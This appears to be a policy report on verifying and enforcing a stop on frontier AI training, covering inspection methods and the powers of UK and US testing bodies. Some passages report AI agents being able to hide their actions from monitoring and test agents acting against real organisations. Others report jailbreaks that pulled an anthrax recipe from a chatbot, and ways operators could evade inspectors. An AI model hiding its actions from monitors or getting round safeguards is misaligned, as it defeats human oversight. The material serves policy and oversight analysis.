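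Those terms would not be enough for an inspector enforcing a ban, who would need to walk around without an escort and send an unredacted report to the regulator. Independence also matters. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged.

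Apollo Research, which tests models for covert disobedience, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. For a stop, the claim could be that no job since a given date has changed the weights of any covered model. The inspector would look for a counterexample in job records, recently saved files and conversations with engineers. Inspectors also benefit from being present early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

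**Declarations and logs.** The operator declares every job, with its purpose, start and end times, and number of chips. Inspectors compare these declarations with the records of the software that assigns chips to jobs, and with storage and billing records, which an operator hiding a job would also have to alter. Declared work has to account for nearly all the available chip time. A site with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a month. If declared work explains 90 per cent of them, the remaining 30,000 are enough for a run of 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit.

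The operator writes most of these records, and even an honest operator's records may be incomplete. METR and Redwood found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified the fixes. Searching logs at this scale also costs money. Experts estimated for Fortune that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

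**Power and network monitoring.** An ordinary meter can show that a site is shut down, but not what a busy site is doing. Even the rhythm-detecting software by Kimpson and colleagues could miss reinforcement learning, because in a run where three quarters of the compute goes into generating the model's attempts, most of the chips are running a model as they would for customers. All the training that OpenAI and Anthropic say they paused in the summer was reinforcement learning or included it.

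Inspectors could also watch or limit the network. In ordinary pre-training, groups of chips exchange an update for every weight at every step, which is 400 gigabytes for a model with 200 billion weights at two bytes each. If the links between groups carried only one gigabyte a second, each exchange would take almost seven minutes instead of about a second. Customers using a trained model would hardly notice, because a small group of chips can answer a question by itself. But some newer training methods exchange updates only once every few hundred steps. At one exchange per 500 steps, the same slow link would add less than a second to each step, so a limit that stops standard training might only slow down a developer who had prepared for it.

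**Re-running samples.** Inspectors can check a run by repeating a small sample of its segments and comparing the resulting weights. For example, a permitted 29-day run that saves a checkpoint every hour has 696 segments. If the operator faked a tenth of them, repeating 29 at random would expose the fraud with about 95 per cent probability, using about 4 per cent of the original compute. Inspectors can check customer work the same way, by repeating a sample of questions on the declared model.

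This proves that the declared work happened, but checking a stop also requires proof that no other work did. An operator could declare that a job needs 100 chips, do it with 60 and train on the other 40. Inspectors would therefore have to measure how fast the work can run and compare that with the time the operator claimed. They would also need the weights, the code and the data, which is more secret information than any other method on the list requires.

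**Checks built into chips.** A chip that signed a record of its work would solve much of the logging problem, because the operator could not rewrite the record without breaking the signature. The chip could report a broad category of work and the number of operations without revealing the model. Some current AI chips can already prove their identity and which firmware they are running, but this falls far short of proving that a job was harmless inference. Representative Foster wants each chip to need an operating licence, which would be especially useful for a stop because chips would be off by default. But the millions of chips already in use would need new firmware or replacement, and their owners would have the time and physical access to tamper with them.

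### A total stop or a partial one

A total stop would make most of these methods unnecessary. If a site with 10,000 chips must shut down completely, its power consumption should fall from about 14 MW to what the lights and pumps need. A thousand chips left running would add 1.4 MW, which would be obvious. Even 100 chips would add 140 kW, and they would need about 290 days to perform 10^24 operations. If the site may keep serving customers, normal changes in demand between afternoon and night could easily hide an extra 1.4 MW. Inspectors at a fully shut-down site also would not see model weights or code, so the company couldn't cite trade secrets as a reason to keep them out.

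A total stop would mostly harm people who have done nothing wrong. On the 2025 estimate, 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute went to inference, much of it for customers who write software or run businesses with these models, and they kept their service during the August pause. A total stop would also halt work that a government should want. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its more secure environments first, and in September it found weaknesses in its defences by running AI agents against them, which it could not have done with every chip off.

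A total stop is easiest to justify in the first few days, when officials know least and the company has the best chance to hide things. In July OpenAI cut off a whole category of work, restored a limited version and reopened the rest case by case. A regulator could follow the same order. While the site is off, inspectors would count the chips, record the hashes of the checkpoints and check the meters. Customer service would restart first, on separate chips with slow links between groups of chips. Research would resume once the company could show what each workload does.

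A shutdown meant to last a few days could last months. OpenAI took 39 days from the shutdown on 20 July to restart its largest run, using its own engineers on its own systems, and was still holding back some smaller experiments afterwards. A government team would know the systems less well and might face a company that wanted it to fail. If the inspectors tried to clear research and customer service together, customers could wait for weeks. The inspectors should accept a rougher check on customer service at first, with random visits and a hard limit on the network, and take longer to clear research.

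## What can the UK AI Security Institute do?

The UK government already employs some of the people who could check that a training run had stopped. Many of them work at AISI, which has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests.

### Staff, money and machines

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute listed more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy and operations teams, and £66 million a year in funding. Its senior scientists have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

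Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget of 28 October added £120 million for AISI. This would raise AISI's annual funding by about 45 per cent, to £96 million, if spread over four years, or nearly treble it if spent in one. The same Budget gave £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, work that is closer to enforcement than AISI's research is.

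AISI also has priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, enough for a serious check of a company's training run. Repeating a 29-hour sample of a month-long run on 10,000 chips would take 290,000 chip-hours. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 chips of roughly H100 class, could do that in a little over two days if it ran nothing else. But inspectors would first need the company's weights, code and data, and AISI has no right to any of them.

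No Act of Parliament created AISI, so ministers can move it, redirect it or close it without a vote. In 2025 they changed its name and emphasis from safety to security. In June its website still placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and in October the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government, led the announcement of AISI's latest tests.

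### What the companies hand over

AISI gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. Each developer decides what kind of access to give, and that determines which tests AISI can run.

Testers can test a model's safeguards through an ordinary interface, sending it text and reading its answers as a customer would. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile, describes four specialists trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to break through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. AISI reports such weaknesses to the company, which tries to fix them and reports back.

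Capability tests, by contrast, require the company to switch off its filters or supply a version of the model that refuses less, as it does for some of AISI's cyber tests. If a model refuses to write an attack program, the tester learns very little about whether it could write one. The company may also supply an unfinished model, as Anthropic did with its checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

With a model's weights, testers could also retrain it to remove its refusals, study its internal workings and run it without the company seeing their questions. AISI can do this with downloadable models such as GLM-5.2, but pre-deployment access to a closed model does not necessarily include the weights.

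AISI's biggest gap for a ban is information about how models are trained. According to The Star, its researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained, although the institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both accounts could be accurate if companies discuss their methods but withhold figures such as training compute, which an official would need to apply a compute threshold. Without those figures, AISI would have to guess a model's training compute from its abilities, even after a month of testing.

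Voluntary access has worked well when everyone involved supported it. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview in April, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

### The interruption of September 2026

Five months later AISI lost that privilege for a time. Earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. In July the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain could lose access to important technology "at the whim of its partners".

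On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI for pre-release testing, the first time it had left the institute out. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

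On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Burnham was in New York that week, promoting AISI as a leader in international AI safety.

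The American reasoning makes some sense. A model that can find flaws in widely used software threatens every unpatched system, and the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official's account also fits AISI's early test of Astra, if American testers had finished with it first. The reason AISI missed Mythos 5.1 is less clear. ITPro treats the omission as Anthropic's decision and the White House request as a second setback, while Mint suggests that Anthropic was following the request.

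On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) attributes this to work with the developers and the US government. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had personally lobbied for access and said a recent summit with King Charles had helped. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country using other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

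The announcement came 20 days after the September launches. If AISI received Opus 5.5 only then, customers already had it, so AISI's tests could not have delayed its release.

Britain had no legal answer to any of this. The United States could ask two companies for a favour without overruling British law or breaking a treaty, because their agreements with AISI were voluntary. If Britain had a statutory right to test models, a company that refused could lose its British customers. Even so, a company forced to choose between the two governments would probably obey the one that controls its headquarters and its chips. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its head office is in London, where a British order could reach its staff, but its owner is American.

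Washington changed its mind within three weeks, which suggests that it gets something from British testing or values the relationship. But Britain would most need access for a ban when the two governments disagreed, which is also when that favour would be hardest to get. AISI could still test a released model as a paying customer, but the safeguards would be on and it would get no warning before release.

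### Could any British law stop a run?

AISI cannot demand a model, enter a building or halt anything. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* stated that the institute "has no statutory power" and that British regulators cannot test an AI system before its release or prevent that release. The laws that might apply to AI mostly take effect when somebody uses a system, so they cover the user rather than the developer. Alex Sobel, who introduced the British superintelligence bill, chairs the committee.

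The Labour Party promised in 2024 to regulate the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The government has not introduced that legislation, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but by mid-October they had not used the power. Courts can strike down regulations that go beyond the purpose of their parent Act, so using this power against a training run would be legally risky.

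The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is a stronger tool with a narrower purpose. It lets ministers block or unwind deals that give somebody control of a sensitive company or asset. Assets include ideas and information, so the Act could cover a sale or licence of model weights. In 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester licensing vision technology to a Chinese company. The Act does not reach a developer that trains its own model on its own chips, because there is no such deal to block. It does cover gaining a right to use equipment, so government lawyers could argue that a large chip rental contract qualifies and seek an interim order during an investigation. That argument is untested, and the developer could avoid it by buying the chips.

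The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in the House of Lords, would put large data centres under a regulator. As introduced, it would also let a minister direct a regulated organisation to act against a cyber threat to national security. A minister might use this power against a data centre whose AI agents were hacking hospitals, but it would be difficult to use against a training run that had not led to any attack.

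The October announcement included possible AI additions to this bill, covering systems that escape human control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine reports that there will be amendments, but the Cabinet Office promises only to "explore" strengthening the bill and the wider regime. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she said the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as the operators of essential services. If so, a hospital attacked by an AI agent would have to report the attack, but the company that built the agent would not.

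The remaining option is to use emergency powers under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make temporary regulations that forbid activities or confiscate property. The government could use such regulations to switch off a data centre. It can make them only if an emergency that threatens serious damage, for example to human welfare, has happened or is about to happen, and existing law is inadequate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although the government can make new ones. The longest prison sentence they can impose is three months. No government used these powers in the Act's first 20 years, even during the pandemic.

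A cyberattack in progress could meet those conditions. In November, an attack that Burnham described as "enabled using AI tools" forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. A training run is a weaker case, because ministers would be acting on a prediction about an unfinished model. AISI's tests of an early checkpoint might be the best evidence they could offer a court, but AISI could run them only if the developer supplied the checkpoint.

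### The regulator that MPs want

Two parliamentary committees called for an AI regulator within ten weeks of each other. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single body to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, contains the more detailed proposal for frontier AI.

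The MPs heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on 13 October, then from four large developers, and finally from AISI and government officials. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne says senior officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act. The developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

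The committee identifies ten gaps in British law. The most important for a ban are the lack of a legal right to test models, weak controls on training and internal use, and the lack of power to stop a company. It notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a public body and a company disagree about safety. If AISI concluded that a model could take over a company's network and the developer disagreed, the developer would decide whether to release the model.

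The MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The table compares what AISI does now with the proposals, as described by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers.

| Task | AISI today | The committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Define what is banned | Supplies test results | Ministers set the limits, using AISI's evidence |
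| Find those who build it | Learns what companies choose to tell it | Mandatory incident reports; protected channels for whistleblowers |
| Inspect them | Tests the models it receives | Independent checks of safety claims; access for evaluators to designated high-risk systems |
| Order a stop | No power | Regulator can pause high-risk training and testing, block a release or suspend a service |
| Check that the stop holds | No power | Reassessment after material changes to a system |

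A ban would most need the power to pause training, and the committee wants the safeguards to apply during development as well as after release. But the regulator would still have to find the training run. Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, so a secret run that goes smoothly produces none. Whistleblowers would help, but the regulator couldn't count on one coming forward. It would be much better able to find runs if developers had to declare large ones in advance and data centres had to register their chips.

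The committee acknowledges the larger difficulty that firms based in the United States and China make most of the advanced models. A British regulator could order a pause at a site in Britain. If the site were in Texas, the regulator could threaten to block the finished model from the British market, but the company could give up that market rather than stop. The MPs therefore also want an international convention. They ask ministers to publish, within three months, their aims for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, and they don't want the negotiations to delay safeguards at home.

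Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, so this reply should come by mid-January 2027. Burnham gave some idea of his position on 30 November, when he told another committee that humans must keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposals for international standards that AISI will publish. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, both on the voluntary basis on which AISI has worked since 2023.

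### Should the tester also be the regulator?

Britain already separates investigation from enforcement in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed and does not assign blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and can ground them. This separation is meant to encourage pilots and engineers to talk more freely to investigators, who cannot punish them, and the same reasoning applies to AISI. When AISI's testers broke through ChatGPT's safeguards in six hours, OpenAI had good reason to listen, but it would have involved its lawyers if the testers could also have suspended the service.

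Separation would also make the evidence more credible. A company on trial would argue that an agency that had already decided to prosecute wanted its tests to support the case, and that argument is weaker against an independent tester. If AISI regulated dangerous AI experiments, it would also have to investigate itself over incidents like the one in July, when its own test agents acted against real organisations, and it could not do so credibly.

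The objection is that companies may share less with any body tied to enforcement, even one with a separate name and office. Under the committee's plan, AISI's evidence would help to set the limits that the regulator enforces, so a cautious company might supply only the finished model, as late as the law allowed and through an ordinary interface. A legal right of access would get AISI the model but not willing help from the engineers who know it best. That help matters because a model can score lower on tests without the instructions its developer recommends, so a company could lower its model's score by withholding them.

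Companies do cooperate with enforcers when they want something in return. Drug makers give regulators far more data than they would show an independent researcher, because they cannot sell a medicine without approval. AI developers would have a similar reason to cooperate if a ban allowed some runs by permission, but not if it had no exceptions, since an inspection could then lead only to a prosecution or to nothing. The objection is therefore much stronger against a total ban than against a threshold with licences. It also depends on voluntary access being reliable, which the events of September make hard to believe.

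Separate bodies would compete for the same scarce experts, and one body's findings might not reach the other. A rule like the one for British doctors, who keep patients' records confidential but must report certain infectious diseases to the authorities, would help with the second problem. AISI could have a legal duty to tell the regulator at once about a short list of results, such as a model completing a full network takeover without help, and share other weaknesses only with the company. Developers would then know before testing began which results would reach the regulator.

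## What can the US testing centre, CAISSI, do?

Most leading developers are American, so the US government can reach their staff and buildings in a way that the British government can't. But its testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no more legal power than AISI and much less money, and it lost two directors in 2026. In June, President Trump also gave the main responsibility for judging new models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect government networks.

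### The centre's duties

The centre's new name comes from Trump's switch from "artificial" to "super" intelligence, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt on 29 September. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could adopt. If Congress adopted a broad definition, a law against superintelligence would need its own, narrower one to avoid banning ordinary AI such as spam filters.

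According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for backdoors in foreign models. Loss of human control, which worries many people who want a ban, isn't among the risks NIST names.

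CAISSI represents American interests abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a duty that fits poorly with a ban. An American ban would work much better if other countries adopted similar rules, so the same officials would have to argue for those rules.

Congress has not written any of these duties into law, so an administration can change them without a vote, as British ministers can with AISI.

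### Money and people

The Associated Press puts the centre's annual budget at $10 million, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million. Both are right. The lower figure includes only the $10 million that Congress appropriates each year, and the higher one also includes $5 million this year from a loan. The loan totals $10 million over two years and comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading computer systems. It can't pay for permanent posts. The same difference largely explains why the Associated Press puts AISI's budget at about eight times the centre's and Transformer puts it at almost six times.

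Testing alone could use up CAISSI's annual appropriation. Making 300 attempts at each of AISI's 71 cyber tasks costs about $213,000 in total, so the appropriation would pay for 47 such exercises a year, with nothing left for salaries.

Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times the centre's staff. Since AISI lists just over 100 technical staff, the American centre probably employs a few dozen people in all. Transformer describes its staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead research at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions.

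### What the companies provide

The centre has agreements with five developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

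Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the centre convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This matters most for weapons, because checking a model's advice on a nuclear device, for example, means comparing it with secret information that officials can't put on an ordinary computer.

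All of this is voluntary. The announced terms cover joint research and evaluations before and after release, but don't mention reporting the compute of a training run. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a DeepLearning.AI article, notes that the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements or what it would do with bad results. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

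Outsiders also can't easily judge the centre's results. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several weaknesses that AISI found, but none that the American centre found. The centre may have passed on its findings privately or in classified form, but in that case Congress and the public can't tell whether its testing is productive.

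### Two directors and a halt to publication

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer links this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned within months. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre still had no permanent leader. The head of NIST is the centre's acting director.

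In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June to the two White House officials involved, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios. Senator Budd's office (2026) published the letter, in which he accepts the NSA's role in testing but asks the officials to let the centre continue its work and publish "to the extent possible". Budd argued that open results help American researchers and that they had made businesses aware of security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models.

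NIST still released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, so the halt wasn't complete. But members of Congress asked about the missing reports in August, and in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing.

Officials then began to move the centre's leadership to the White House. On 12 October The Information reported a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to transfer there and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In a Reuters story, a White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had also asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally.

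Critics see an attempt at political control, and told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute findings to please technology companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, sees a wider push to treat model safety as a security matter that officials can decide in secret. The dismissal of Burns and the halt to publication support the critics' view, because both reduced the centre's independence without giving it more influence.

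Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, and events in June also support this view. When the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the centre had apparently tested the technology days before, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. Transformer concludes that the testing and briefing made little difference, because the treasury secretary, the chief of staff and a former AI adviser were arguing the matter out among themselves. A centre based in the White House might at least have been present for those discussions.

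Under a ban, a short chain of command would let a warning reach the president while a month-long run was still going, but it would also let one official suppress the warning. The present president has called warnings about AI a "hoax", so a ban passed against his wishes would rely on testers who answered to people opposed to it. Informal influence is also easily lost. Cairncross lost his job less than six weeks after the report that the three officials would work for him, and Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, replaced him, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A law that fixed the centre's duties, gave its director a set term and required the centre to publish its findings would protect them better than any reporting line.

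### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 divides the government's work on powerful models among several agencies, mostly for defence against cyberattacks. Officials had considered stricter terms, including mandatory approval of new models, and one draft allowed 90 days for review. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Trump cancelled a signing planned for late May because he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and feared that it would slow competition with China. The version he signed provides for up to 30 days of review, and developers can choose whether to participate.

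*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) creates a category called "covered frontier model". Agencies measure a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides whether the model passes the threshold. A developer can ask for that decision while a model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose.

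The table lists the main roles. The Energy Department's role comes from a related presidential memorandum of 5 June, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Body | Role | What it could add to a ban |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Runs the benchmark and decides which models are covered | Judgement of hacking ability; foreign intelligence |
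| Treasury | Leads on the voluntary framework; runs a clearinghouse for software flaws | Knowledge of which flaws AI is finding |
| CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Helps to design the tests; directs the defence of civilian agencies | Knowledge of how exposed government systems are |
| NIST, which houses CAISSI | Advises through the commerce secretary | Broad capability tests; working contacts with five developers |
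| Energy Department | Helps industry to secure data centres | Secure sites, weapons scientists and large computers |

The order specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Because this includes development, officials can't use the section to demand approval for a training run. Congress could still create a licence, and the government keeps its powers under other laws, which is how Commerce was able to act against Anthropic about ten days after the order.

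The order would be a poor basis for a ban even without that clause. Its threshold measures only cyber ability, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The 30 days come after the model has been built, and the developer's own staff can use it throughout. The Congressional Research Service adds that a voluntary scheme has gaps if big developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks, and that the order provides no new money.

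The developer's right to ask about a model still in development is more useful, because a licensing law could turn it into a duty to ask before training starts. The agencies would already have a procedure for answering.

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but has kept it private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that staff from those and other companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, attended meetings on 4 August, but that uninvited companies don't know what the framework contains. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House still had not released it.

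The government has good reason to hide the benchmark, since developers could train on published tasks and attackers could learn what the government fails to detect. The case for hiding the framework is much weaker, because the order doesn't classify it and it covers matters such as confidentiality and access. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Under a criminal ban, a court could hardly imprison someone for crossing a threshold that the government had refused to publish, so the NSA would have to declassify its threshold or Congress would have to write another one.

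### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September the administration was relying on companies to check themselves. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and to stop the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team and independent outside auditors check that these controls work, and an independent committee oversees the internal team. The accord is voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains.

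Microsoft has a testing agreement with the centre but didn't sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but aren't among the five companies with announced testing agreements. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role is left for government testers if the companies hire their own.

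Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names three more leaders, who run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the government's personnel office. None of them runs a laboratory that tests models.

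The Force's stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, who was Susie Wiles when Trump announced the Force and is now Stephen Miller. It must also report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which would be about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

Its first visible work has been on the accord. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the Force met the companies in early December, and that they promised to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. The independent committee that will judge compliance is due to meet by 31 January. For now, the auditors work for the companies they audit. If they do see training as it happens, a later law could make their access compulsory and have them report to a public agency.

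### Where the knowledge would be

If Congress passed a ban next year, CAISSI would know the most about how leading models behave, because it has tested models from competing companies with their safeguards reduced. It could help write a capability test within weeks. It could not run the inspections, and its few dozen staff would struggle even to test every covered model repeatedly.

The NSA has far greater resources than CAISSI and holds the only official American threshold for dangerous models. It also has experience with the models themselves, since it kept working with Anthropic while the Defense Department was removing the company from its own systems. But the NSA's surveillance powers are directed abroad, and most of the companies under a ban would be in the United States. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has a use for a model that is very good at hacking and might rather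 keep such a model secret than destroy it.

The Energy Department's national laboratories are best suited to the physical side of the work. They design and maintain nuclear weapons, so they already have guarded buildings, staff with security clearances and people who can recognise a dangerous answer about a bomb. They also have their own supercomputers, whereas CAISSI rented servers to test GLM-5.2. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has more than 40,000 chips of roughly H100 class. If a developer trained a model on 10,000 chips for a month, El Capitan could repeat a 29-hour sample of that run in about seven hours. Matching the weights exactly would be harder, because El Capitan uses AMD chips and most developers train on other makes. The work would also delay nuclear weapons research, which is El Capitan's main use.

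The laboratories have less practice in evaluating general-purpose models, and they have close ties to the industry. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the Genesis Mission, which brings the laboratories together with companies and universities to use AI for science. A department that wants those companies' help with research has a reason to be lenient with them.

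None of these three agencies routinely sees how much compute a training run uses. The June order is based on hacking ability, and the centre's agreements give it finished or nearly finished models, so all three would start from nothing under a ban defined by the number of training operations. The Commerce Department's export control bureau came closer to seeing compute use when it surveyed large developers under Biden's order.

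Transformer reports that some on the House Science Committee have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, War or State departments, partly because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would also rely on the Energy Department, while Sanders and Casar would build a new department. Moving the centre's testers into a national laboratory would be quicker than building a new department, and it would give them secure computers and some distance from Commerce. But the testers might leave instead of moving. The centre has already had a turbulent year, most of its specialists could earn more at the companies they test, and a rival employer could leave whole areas of its work unstaffed by hiring only a few of them.

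## Which US laws could stop a training run?

CAISI, the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories can evaluate a model, but none of them can order its developer to stop training. The Commerce Department came closer in June 2026, when it used export-control law to force two Anthropic models out of use about a day after Amazon warned officials of a problem. But export-control law covers transfers abroad or to foreigners, so it doesn't apply to a training run that American engineers carry out in the United States.

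### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block most hacking requests. Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, went to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

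Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said they called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes his demand that the company obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties.

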